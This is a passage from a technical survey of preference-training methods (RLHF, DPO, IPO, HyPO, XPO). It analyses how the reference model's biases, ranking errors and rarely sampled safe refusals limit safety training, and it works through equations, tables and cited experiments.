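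They also describe an extreme form, "preference collapse", in which the trained model ignores a minority preference entirely. Their formula produces this only when the reference model gives an answer a share of exactly 0 or 1, but they introduce it with a split of 99% to 1%, which the reward can still reverse. As evidence, they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and calculated how the reference model divides its probability within each pair. It usually gave nearly all of the probability to one answer, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even.

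They suggest that differences in length may explain this, which seems likely, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability. It also limits what the finding means for safety, because an extreme ratio between two particular texts is weak evidence about p, which is a sum over all acceptable answers.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to remove the reference's influence by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. On OPT-1.3B, this raised perplexity above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty, and the answers no longer read as natural language. Their working version applies the bonus only to answers that are fairly likely under the reference and keeps a penalty relative to the reference for the rest. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. With an over-specialised reference, however,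 the rare safe answers could easily be among those still penalised relative to the reference.

### Whether another divergence removes the inheritance

Xiao and colleagues claim further that replacing the KL divergence with any other f-divergence leaves the bias in place. An f-divergence compares two distributions using a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · f( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

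Choosing f(u) = u · ln u gives the standard KL penalty, and f(u) = −ln u gives the forward KL divergence, in which the two distributions swap places. Xiao and colleagues base their claim on a formula in which the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) times the inverse of f′ at r(y)/β. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, print the same simplified formula, but then rewrite it with the terms that enforce valid probabilities inside the inverse. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, prove the corrected form, which in the notation used here is

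π*(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ) / β )

The number λ is the same for every answer to a prompt and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the standard KL penalty, the inverse is an exponential, so λ can be factored out as a constant and the simplified formula is correct. Other divergences don't allow this. With the forward KL divergence, for example, the simplified formula gives an answer with reward 1 twice the weight of an answer with reward 2.

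The claim about equal rewards still holds after the correction. Two answers with the same reward have the same value inside the inverse, so their reference probabilities are multiplied by the same number. GX-Chen and colleagues separately derive the optimum for the forward KL divergence as βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is again a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards give equal denominators here too, so the nine-to-one ratio stays the same, although many researchers expect the forward direction to preserve variety because it penalises a policy for dropping answers that the reference gives.

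The proof by Wu and colleagues assumes that the reference model gives every answer a positive probability, and that f′ is invertible and undefined at zero. Both directions of KL divergence and the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence meet the conditions on f′, but the chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)², doesn't. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) covers the chi-squared case with a result for strictly convex functions. Under this result, answers with low enough rewards can have a probability of exactly zero, but answers with equal rewards still have their reference probabilities multiplied by the same factor.

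Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is an exception. Its f is piecewise linear, so it is not strictly convex. Moving probability from scripts to refusals incurs the same penalty whichever refusals receive it. Many mixtures of curt and helpful refusals are therefore equally good optima, and the objective does not favour the reference's ratio.

Another exception concerns answers to which the reference gives zero probability. The forward KL divergence includes no penalty for adding such answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under forward KL regularisation can give one of them positive probability if that answer's reward exceeds that of every answer the reference does give and β is small enough. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, say that preference collapse persists under any f-divergence.

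Between safe and unsafe answers, the choice of divergence matters a great deal. Assuming equal rewards within each group and one of the smooth divergences above, setting the derivative of the objective with respect to q to zero gives the gap needed for a safe rate q:

Δ = β · [ f′(q/p) − f′((1−q)/(1−p)) ]

The table applies this to a 99% safe rate with β = 0.1. Since β has a different effect under each divergence, the useful comparison is within each row.

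| Penalty | Gap from p = 0.5 | Gap from p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KL | 0.46 | 1.15 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Forward KL | 4.95 | 9.99 |
| Chi-squared | 0.39 | 198 |

With Jensen–Shannon, the specialised reference needs a reward gap only about 1.3 times as large as the general one. With chi-squared, the ratio is about 500, because the gap grows in proportion to rarity rather than to its logarithm. With forward KL, starting from p = 0.001, a gap of just 0.20 brings the safe rate to 50%, compared with 0.69 under the standard penalty. Reaching 99% takes a gap of almost 10, because the forward KL penalty rises steeply as the policy moves away from the scripts that the reference favoured. Changing the divergence mostly doesn't remove the bias between equally rewarded answers, but it does change how much reward a rare safe answer needs.

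### Whether the penalty becomes infinite

The KL penalty grows without bound as the reference probability of a safe answer tends to zero, but it is finite at any probability above zero, so a large enough reward can still bring the answer back. A stronger version of the inheritance argument, that no reward could do so, is wrong because a very small probability is not zero.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so the penalty is zero however rare the safe answers are. The first small increase in the safe rate is almost free as well. If the proportions within each group stay fixed, the rate at which the penalty grows as q rises is

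β · [ ln(q/(1−q)) − ln(p/(1−p)) ]

The marginal KL penalty is zero at q = p. For the specialised reference, it rises to 2.3β at a safe rate of 1%, 6.9β at 50% and 11.5β at 99%. The optimum lies where the marginal penalty equals the reward gap, which gives the odds rule again. A positive gap therefore always moves the optimum some way towards safety, and the penalty only limits how far.

The penalty also has a ceiling. Making the policy certain to give one answer y incurs a penalty of β · ln(1/π_ref(y)). For a particular 40-token refusal with a probability of 0.7 per token, that is 1.43 units of reward at β = 0.1. But safety allows any acceptable answer, and making the policy certain to give one of these, in the reference's own proportions, incurs a penalty of only β · ln(1/p), where p is the reference's total probability of giving an acceptable answer. For p = 0.001, that is 0.69 units. Both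 ceilings grow without limit as the probability shrinks, but only logarithmically, so a safe answer a billion times rarer adds about 2.1 units.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the optimum gives zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under the reference. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that, on tasks where an answer either succeeds or fails, the optimum is the reference itself if the reference never succeeds. But a standard language model calculates token probabilities with a softmax, which makes them all positive, so every finite answer has some chance under the reference unless the developers block certain tokens. If that chance is tiny, the answer is hard to find by sampling, a difficulty the closed form doesn't take into account.

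KL penalties explode in some other uses of reinforcement learning. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studies continuous-action policies trained against a reference fitted to expert behaviour. The experimenters fixed the reference's mean action at a level that achieved 60% of the best performance, then gradually reduced its variance. As the variance approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded and training became unstable. With a Gaussian reference, the log density at a fixed distance from the mean falls towards minus infinity in proportion to one over the variance. A language model could approach this only if its token probabilities became similarly extreme, and a reference that still answers safely once in a thousand or even once in a million attempts is nowhere near that point.

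## How DPO carries over the reference policy's ranking errors

The reference policy enters DPO's loss through the probabilities it assigns to the two answers in each preference pair, rather than through an explicit KL term. If the reference gives the rejected answer the higher probability, DPO can greatly reduce its loss while the trained policy still ranks that answer higher.

### From the RLHF optimum to the DPO loss

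Rafailov and colleagues take the logarithm of the RLHF optimum and rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β · ln[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · ln Z(x)

Z(x) is infeasible to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap between their rewards. Write y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, and define two margins:

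policy margin: m = ln π(y⁺|x) − ln π(y⁻|x)

reference margin: m_ref = ln π_ref(y⁺|x) − ln π_ref(y⁻|x)

The reward gap is then β(m − m_ref), and the DPO loss on a pair is

L = −ln σ( β · (m − m_ref) )

The DPO loss is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with β · ln(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. This substitution doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can learn under the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward can be put in this form by adding a term that depends only on the prompt. Adding that term doesn't change the predicted choices or the optimal policy.

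The loss depends only on the relative margin, m − m_ref, which measures how far training has shifted the pair towards the preferred answer. A low loss means that the preferred answer's probability has risen relative to the rejected answer's, but the rejected answer may still be more probable.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with a measure called contextual preference accuracy, the share of judgements for which training moved the probability ratio in the direction of the judge's choice, with half credit for no movement. Wills, Li and colleagues prove that this accuracy falls short of its maximum by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, so minimising the loss maximises the accuracy. But a policy could reach the maximum and still give the rejected answer the higher probability in every pair that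 the reference misranked.

### The gradient weight

The gradient of the loss on one pair is

−β · σ( −β(m − m_ref) ) · ∇m

∇m is the direction in weight space that raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's. The σ term is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the pair affects the update. It is close to 1 if training has moved the pair far in the wrong direction, and close to 0 if it has moved the pair far in the right direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

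At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the relative margin is zero and the weight is σ(0) = 1/2. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that this holds for every pair. A pair that the reference misranks by 50 nats starts with the same weight as one it ranks correctly by 50 nats.

The other factor, ∇m, doesn't vanish either, so DPO's gradients don't vanish at the outset when the preferred answer is rare. In a simple model with one adjustable score (logit) per answer, m is the difference between two scores, and its gradient is the same however improbable the answers are. DPO also takes the rare answer from the dataset, so the policy doesn't have to sample it first.

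The weight becomes a problem later in training. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, give an example with β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1. The relative margin is 2, so the weight has fallen to 0.119. But the policy still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. They call this "premature satisfaction".

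The effect looks stronger at β = 1 than it would in most DPO runs. Yuan and colleagues use β = 0.01 or 0.1 for DPO, and at those values a relative margin of 2 gives a weight of 0.495 or 0.45. But margins between whole answers are often tens of nats, which makes the effect strong again. The table tracks a pair with a reference margin of −20 at β = 0.1. The last column shows what the weight would be if the reference margin were zero.

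| Policy margin | Relative margin | DPO weight | Weight with a neutral reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| −10 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| −6.1 | 13.9 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| +9.4 | 29.4 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

By the time the two answers are equally probable, the weight DPO gives the pair is about a quarter of what it would be with a neutral reference. The smaller weight slows learning but doesn't stop it. DPO settles on a wrong ranking only when judges disagree, because if every judgement favours the same answer, the gradient on the pair keeps pointing the same way and enough steps would reverse any ranking.

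### How much agreement a reversal needs

Suppose a share α of judges choose y⁺ and the rest choose y⁻. The dissenting judgements enter the loss with the answers swapped, so they pull in the opposite direction with weight σ(β(m − m_ref)). The two pulls balance when

α · σ( −β(m − m_ref) ) = (1 − α) · σ( β(m − m_ref) )

which gives

m = m_ref + (1/β) · ln[ α / (1 − α) ]

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result for the ideal solution of both DPO and RLHF, assuming preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

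The pair in the table has a reference margin of −20. With β = 0.1 and 80% of judges agreeing on the preferred answer, the ideal solution shifts the margin by 13.9, to −6.1, so the rejected answer is still about 460 times as probable as the preferred one. The ranking reverses only when agreement exceeds 88%. At 95% agreement, the shift is 29.4, which takes the margin to +9.4.

Collecting more judgements does not change the ideal margin if the agreement rate stays the same. With an 80 to 20 split, ten thousand judgements give a more precise estimate of the rate than ten do, but the margin is −6.1 in both cases. To make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one, a developer needs a higher agreement rate, a smaller β or a different reference.

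Chen and colleagues also state the condition in terms of the loss. A policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if its loss on that pair is at most −ln σ(−β · m_ref). The loss starts at 0.693 (ln 2) for every pair. For a reference margin of −20 at β = 0.1, it must fall to 0.127 or lower. The two conditions are equivalent because the required loss is minus the logarithm of the threshold agreement.

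| Reference margin | Agreement needed at β = 0.01 | Agreement needed at β = 0.1 | Loss needed at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 51% | 62% | 0.474 |
| −20 | 55% | 88% | 0.127 |
| −50 | 62% | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| −200 | 88% | all but 2 in a billion | 0.000000002 |

The share of judges who must agree for DPO to correct a misranked pair depends on the product of β and the reference margin, so dividing β by ten has the same effect as dividing the margin by ten. At β = 0.01, a slim majority is enough for most misranked pairs.

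These thresholds also assume that one set of rewards can explain all the comparisons. Suppose 80% of judges prefer answer A to B, and 80% prefer B to C. Log-odds add under the Bradley–Terry model, so 94% should prefer A to C. If only 70% do, no rewards fit all three rates, and DPO's fit is a compromise between them. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network doesn't remove this error. Because of it, a pair can fail to flip even though its agreement rate is above the threshold.

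### Rankings before and after DPO

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. DPO barely changed the ranking accuracy of two open 7-billion-parameter models, Tülu 2 and Zephyr. On the test set of HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences, Tülu went from 46.7% to 46.1% and Zephyr from 46.2% to 46.5%. On Alpaca Farm, another preference dataset, Tülu went from 41.9% to 42.1% and Zephyr from 41.5% to 42.1%.

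Those comparisons could reflect poor generalisation, since the two models may not have trained on similar pairs. Chen and colleagues therefore ran DPO themselves on HH-RLHF, using three model sizes with three random seeds each, and tracked the rankings of the training pairs. In the Pythia 2.8B run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model misranked by the time validation loss reached its lowest point. The loss fell mostly because DPO widened the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

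*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* attributes these errors to the DPO objective, but its own theory allows another explanation. The Alpaca Farm dataset has several votes per pair, so the paper could calculate the ranking accuracy of the ideal DPO solution. For four preference-trained models, the median ideal accuracy over values of β from 0.01 to 10 was between 93% and 99%, while the observed accuracy was between 40% and 42%. If the ideal solution corrects most rankings, actual training runs keep the errors mainly because they stop far short of it.

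The ideal accuracies are probably too high, however. Chen and colleagues treat a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1, which at β = 10 shifts a margin by only 0.7 nats. A shift that small should leave most misranked answers misranked, yet the lowest ideal accuracy they report is 90% or more for three of the four models. The observed accuracies and the small share of flipped pairs don't depend on this calculation.

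Higher ranking accuracy is not always better. Early in the Pythia run, ranking accuracy rose along with the win rate, which is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to the reference's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

In more recent work, Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 61,000 training pairs, for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, an SFT model, and one that had already had preference training. Even the preference-trained model, the strongest of the three, misranked about 45% of the pairs.

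*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports that reference margins have a standard deviation of 46.69 nats, while the reward shifts the margin by only 0.20 nats on average. It concludes that DPO optimises a different objective from RLHF on nearly half of all pairs. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the two methods have the same ideal solution, so a reward too weak to reverse a wrong ranking in DPO is also too weak at the RLHF optimum.

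The same paper tested DPO with references corrupted to three degrees and found that the win rate fell further as the corruption grew. Standard DPO also starts training from the reference's weights, so this result doesn't show whether the drop came from the worse starting point or from the reference's role in the loss.

### Length and the safety of a pair

Many of these ranking errors have little to do with answer quality, because judges tend to prefer longer answers, which have lower probabilities. In one of the pairs that Chen and colleagues list as hardest to learn, the preferred answer is a long paragraph on how to choose a VPN, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." The reference margin is −457.6, mostly because of the difference in length. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens raises the accuracies of Tülu and Zephyr to between 49% and 55%. Yuan and colleagues did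 not make this correction for their figure of 45%.

For safety, a difference in response length can hide the reference's tendency to answer unsafely. In the password example, suppose the reference answers safely once in a thousand attempts. Once it has begun to decline, it gives each token of a particular 40-token refusal a probability of 0.7. It gives each token of a particular 300-token script a probability of 0.8. The log-probabilities are then about −21 for the refusal and −67 for the script, so the reference margin is +46. The reference ranks this pair correctly but still supplies a script 99.9% of the time, because that 99.9% is spread over a huge number of different scripts.

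For safety, the odds rule for the whole group of safe answers therefore matters more than the ranking of two texts. If the reference model gives safe answers a total probability of p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.69 is enough to make them the majority. That gap corresponds to 67% of judges preferring the safe answer, so a safe majority is considerably easier to reach than the 88% threshold for a pair with a margin of −20 suggests.

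### Clipping the reference margin

Yuan and colleagues propose a one-line change to DPO, called Hybrid-DPO or HyPO. It replaces the relative margin with

m − max(0, m_ref)

On pairs that the reference ranks correctly, HyPO is identical to DPO. On misranked pairs, it sets the reference margin to zero, so its weights are those in the last column of the first table. With a reference margin of −20, β = 0.1 and 80% agreement, the ideal policy margin is +13.9 under HyPO, compared with −6.1 under DPO.

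To test the change alone, they trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO and with HyPO, using the same SFT checkpoint, β = 0.01 and otherwise identical settings. HyPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, HyPO's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 28.8%, compared with 24.3% for DPO. DPO with an added supervised loss on the preferred answers reached 26.1%.

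The headline average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO comes from a fuller version, which combines the one-line change with a reference that has already been through preference training and a required extra margin of 10 nats on every pair. The one-line change accounts for only part of that gain.

HyPO still misranked about 40% of held-out pairs. At β = 0.01, the ideal DPO solution reverses most rankings with little agreement, so the remaining errors probably come more from short training (Yuan and colleagues made a single pass through the data) and differences in length than from the reference term.

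Yuan and colleagues didn't test HyPO on safety, and the benefit there could be small. HyPO differs from DPO only when the reference margin is negative, so it would change nothing for the refusal and script with a margin of +46. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it can also do harm when a label is wrong. If the reference rightly gave a refusal a higher probability than a script, but a judge mistakenly chose the script, HyPO would push towards the script harder than DPO would.

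### One label per pair

The 88% threshold applies only if the data show how judges split on each pair, but most preference datasets give only one label per pair or the majority's choice. Every pair then looks unanimous, so its log-odds are infinite. Wills and colleagues show that the predictor with the lowest logistic loss gives these log-odds, so the best relative margin is infinite too.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains that if one answer always beats another, the optimal policy gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty β is. This can happen by chance when 80% of people prefer an answer but the dataset contains only a few judgements, all in its favour. The penalty would therefore hardly constrain a model flexible enough to fit every label separately,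 and such a model could reverse every ranking error in its training data, including the one with a margin of −20.

The objection is correct about the minimum of the loss but less accurate about actual training. A language model uses the same weights for every pair. When similar prompts have conflicting labels, the model tends to learn something close to their average unless it memorises them individually, and that average depends on the agreement rate. Developers also usually stop training before the model memorises much. Most of the smaller models that Chen and colleagues trained reached their lowest validation loss after one pass through the data, when few rankings had flipped. Even if the margin on a memorised pair grows without limit, that doesn't make the model safer on a new prompt.

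Overfitting also weakens the protection the reference is supposed to provide. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. A single DPO run can therefore keep many of the reference's wrong rankings while losing some of its good behaviour.

RLHF may suffer less from this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF's separate reward model usually underfits labels that look unanimous, partly because developers regularise it. Its reward gaps stay finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. RLHF and DPO can therefore produce quite different policies from data with one label per pair.

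Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO) to restore the penalty. Its loss on a pair is

( m − m_ref − 1/(2β) )²

The loss is lowest when the policy margin exceeds the reference margin by exactly 1/(2β), and it rises if the gap grows beyond that. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that this squared form keeps the policy's log-probability ratios close to the reference's, but that minimising DPO's loss on a finite dataset does not.

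IPO prevents overfitting by limiting how far training shifts the margin between two answers, which also limits how much of the reference's error it can correct. At β = 0.1 the target shift is 5 nats, so a reference margin of −20 becomes −15 even if every judge prefers the answer the reference ranks lower. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy with zero IPO loss ranks the pair wrongly if the reference margin is below −1/(2β). Reversing a margin of −20 therefore requires β below 0.025.

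Raising β in DPO involves a similar trade-off. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting to errors in the reward, but a large β leaves it strongly biased. The paper proposes χPO, which adds chi-squared regularisation so that a smaller β is enough to avoid overfitting. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), the guarantees for χPO and for DPO with an added supervised loss require the data to cover only the target policy, rather than every possible policy. However, the 2024 paper constructs a case in which DPO with the supervised loss fails. At the same β, χPO also holds back rare safe answers more strongly than DPO does.

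Even when DPO reverses a wrong ranking, the result can be misleading, because the loss constrains only the ratio between the two answers. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives an example in which DPO lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer, as several experimenters have observed. Suppose the probability of one refusal falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, while that of one script falls from 0.5 to 0.0001. The log-probability margin rises from −6.2 to +1.6, which puts the pair in the right order. But the refusal is now half as likely, and the script's lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which could include other working scripts.

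## Why rarely sampled safe answers cost more data

The calculations so far assume that the training data contain safe answers. DPO can raise the probability of a refusal only if a preference pair includes one, and PPO and GRPO can do so only if the policy generates one. A reward model may score refusals far above password-stealing scripts, but this makes no difference while the policy generates only scripts.

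When safe answers are rarely sampled, training takes longer to reach the optimal policy, and a run of ordinary length may end before reaching it. This is a separate problem from the KL penalty, which determines which policy is optimal.

### Waiting for a safe answer

A policy with safe-answer probability p needs 1/p samples on average to produce one safe answer. For the password request, that is 2 samples from the general reference and 1,000 from the specialised one.

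Preference training also needs pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe answer. If a policy gives a safe answer with probability p, two sampled answers include exactly one safe answer with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for the general reference and 0.2% for the specialised one. If developers sample 10,000 pairs from the specialised reference on prompts like this, about 20 will contain one refusal and one script. In nearly all the others, the judge chooses between two scripts and will probably pick the one that works better.

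GRPO has the same difficulty. In a group of 16 answers sampled from the specialised reference, the chance that none is safe is 0.999¹⁶, or 98.4%. If all 16 answers are scripts with the same score, each score equals the group average and the reward produces no update. If their scores differ, the update favours the better scripts. In both cases, the policy gets no signal that refusing would have scored higher.

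| p under the reference | Samples per safe answer | Pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer | Groups of 16 with no safe answer | Reward gap for 99% safety at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 0.002% | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 18% | 19% | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2% | 85% | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 98.4% | 1.15 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 99.998% | 1.84 |

The specialised reference needs 2.5 times the reward gap of the general one but 500 times the samples, because the reward gap grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/p itself. A developer can compensate for the larger reward gap by dividing β by 2.5, but has no equally simple way to compensate for the extra samples.

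Learning would still be slow at first even if the gradient were averaged over unlimited samples. In a simple model with one adjustable score for safe answers, the gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the probability of a safe answer. At the start of training, this gradient is 250 times smaller for the specialised reference than for the general one. It grows as p rises, so most of the delay comes at the beginning, when safe answers are rarest.

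A model's average safe rate can hide prompts on which it rarely samples a safe answer. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's coverage by averaging 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of a highest-reward answer. Suppose the safe answers are the highest-reward ones, and p is 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half. The average safe rate is about 25%, but the average number of samples per safe answer is 501. In the paper's idealised version of training, which solves each step exactly, the number of updates that is enough to guarantee a good policy grows with the logarithm of this average. For a simplified PPO that learns from samples, the number of samples that is enough grows linearly with it.

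Training loss is a poor guide to coverage. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the KL divergence from the data distribution kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. KL divergence is an average, so it can fall even as a few good answers become much rarer.

### An experiment with a film quotation

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of rare sampling in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation, so they could directly measure the starting probability of the rewarded answer. They also fine-tuned a second copy of each model on data in which a fifth of the examples were the quotation, then gave it the same reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation.

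| Model | Original, before RL | Original, after RL | Fine-tuned, before RL | Fine-tuned, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

A starting rate of 3.52% was enough for almost complete success, after about 40 steps with little progress, but rates below 0.5% were not. The threshold probably depends on the number of samples and the length of training, so a figure of about 1% can't be assumed to hold in general. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of rare sampling from that of the KL penalty, since fine-tuning presumably changed the reference as well as the starting policy. But Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in testing before or after training, as one would expect if it never received a reward.

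*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) presents this limit as a theorem from earlier work. Under ordinary sampling and a standard KL penalty, any correct answer with a non-negligible probability after training already had a non-negligible probability under the reference model. The paper concludes that such methods are fundamentally unable to make new answers reachable. But the theorem sets the threshold for "negligible" below what the run's samples can detect, so it covers only answers that the run is unlikely to see. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of an answer with reward 1 against one with reward 0 by about 22,000, which would make many rare answers common. The difficulty is finding those answers, and a larger sampling budget would lower the threshold.

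Partial credit can help a policy find answers it rarely samples. Clay and colleagues also tried rewarding Qwen3-1.7B for text close to the quotation, and its success rate rose to nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, a right-or-wrong reward raised another model's success rate only to 10.2%, but credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Safety training might similarly give partial credit to an answer that supplies the script with a warning, in the hope that the policy will then learn to refuse.

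Training could make safe answers rarer even while it raises the average reward. Suppose a policy refuses 10% of the time (reward 1), supplies a script with a warning 80% of the time (reward 0.9) and supplies a plain script 10% of the time (reward 0). In a model with one adjustable score per kind of answer, the first small update raises the average reward but lowers the probability of refusing, because warned scripts are sampled more often and their score rises faster. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves that there is a case in which the best answer initially takes at most six samples to find, yet REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, makes it exponentially rare before its probability recovers. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this. The case is a worst-case construction, but it shows that an answer with a moderate probability at the start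 won't necessarily keep it throughout training.

### The coverage coefficient and its lower bounds

The coverage coefficient extends 1/p to any target policy. For a target π*, it is

C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and answers

Suppose the target answers the password request safely 99% of the time and keeps the reference's relative probabilities among safe answers and among unsafe answers. Then C is 0.99/p, which is about 2 for the general reference and 990 for the specialised one.

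Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use this quantity to describe what exploration costs. They begin with online DPO, in which the current policy writes two answers to each prompt, a judge or program scores them, and DPO trains on all the pairs collected so far. In the worst case, the number of scored answers it needs is at least of the order of

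min( C, exp(R_max/β) )

where R_max is the largest possible reward. If a script scores 0, a refusal scores 1.15 and β is 0.1, the second term is about 99,000. The first is 990, so the bound is of the order of a thousand scored answers, in line with the simple arithmetic.

A larger β lowers the bound because the optimum can't multiply any answer's probability by more than exp(R_max/β), which also caps C. With β = 1 and the same rewards, the limit is 3.2, but the optimum gives safe answers only 0.3% of the time. The larger β makes the optimum easier to find by leaving it almost as unsafe as the reference, so it doesn't reduce the data needed to learn a safe policy.

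Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove the data bound in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. For a single prompt with two possible answers and any β below about 0.087, they show that some reference policy can keep online DPO well short of the optimum for at least ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. The probability of this failure doesn't shrink as β does. The bound is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. Their argument also covers offline DPO on pairs sampled from the reference policy.

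The proof behind these figures chooses a different reference for each β, with a rarer good answer as β falls, so the figures don't show that lowering β exponentially increases the data needed to correct a given reference. For a fixed reference with p = 0.001, C never exceeds 1,000, however small β becomes, as long as the proportions among its safe answers don't change.

Foster and colleagues then prove a lower bound of the same form on computation, measured by the number of answers an algorithm samples from the model. It applies to every algorithm in their framework, including those with much more sophisticated exploration than online DPO. The proof uses a problem with one high-reward answer hidden among many. An algorithm can search through possible model weights until it finds some that produce the answer, which takes time exponential in the number of features, or it can sample from the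 reference model until the answer appears, which takes about C samples. The only alternative is to have a large share of all possible answers scored.

The bound assumes a linear-softmax policy:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩ / β )

Here φ(x,y) is a fixed list of numerical features for each prompt and answer, and training changes only the weights θ on those features. This resembles training only the last layer of a language model. The setup also assumes that some θ gives the optimal policy. Real preference training usually changes the features too, although Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning often behaves as if the features were nearly fixed.

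The theorem's more important limitation for safety is that its hidden answer is unlike anything else the algorithm can learn from. A language model that already refuses to help someone read a partner's messages may need few examples to learn to refuse the password request as well. The theorem shows that no algorithm in the framework can avoid the extra sampling in every case, but a particular safety run may avoid much of it.

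### What an exploration bonus saves

Online DPO explores passively, trying only the answers its current policy happens to sample. Xie and colleagues propose Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which adds a bonus for trying different answers. At each step, XPO compares one answer from the current policy with one from the reference. Its loss is the usual DPO term plus a small constant times the sum of ln π(y|x) over the reference's answers. Minimising the added term makes those answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers that the reference rarely gives.

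For the password request, 999 in 1,000 of the reference's answers are scripts, so the bonus lowers the probability of scripts before the policy has generated a refusal. The freed probability can go to irrelevant or garbled text as easily as to refusals, and the preference data then have to rule that text out.

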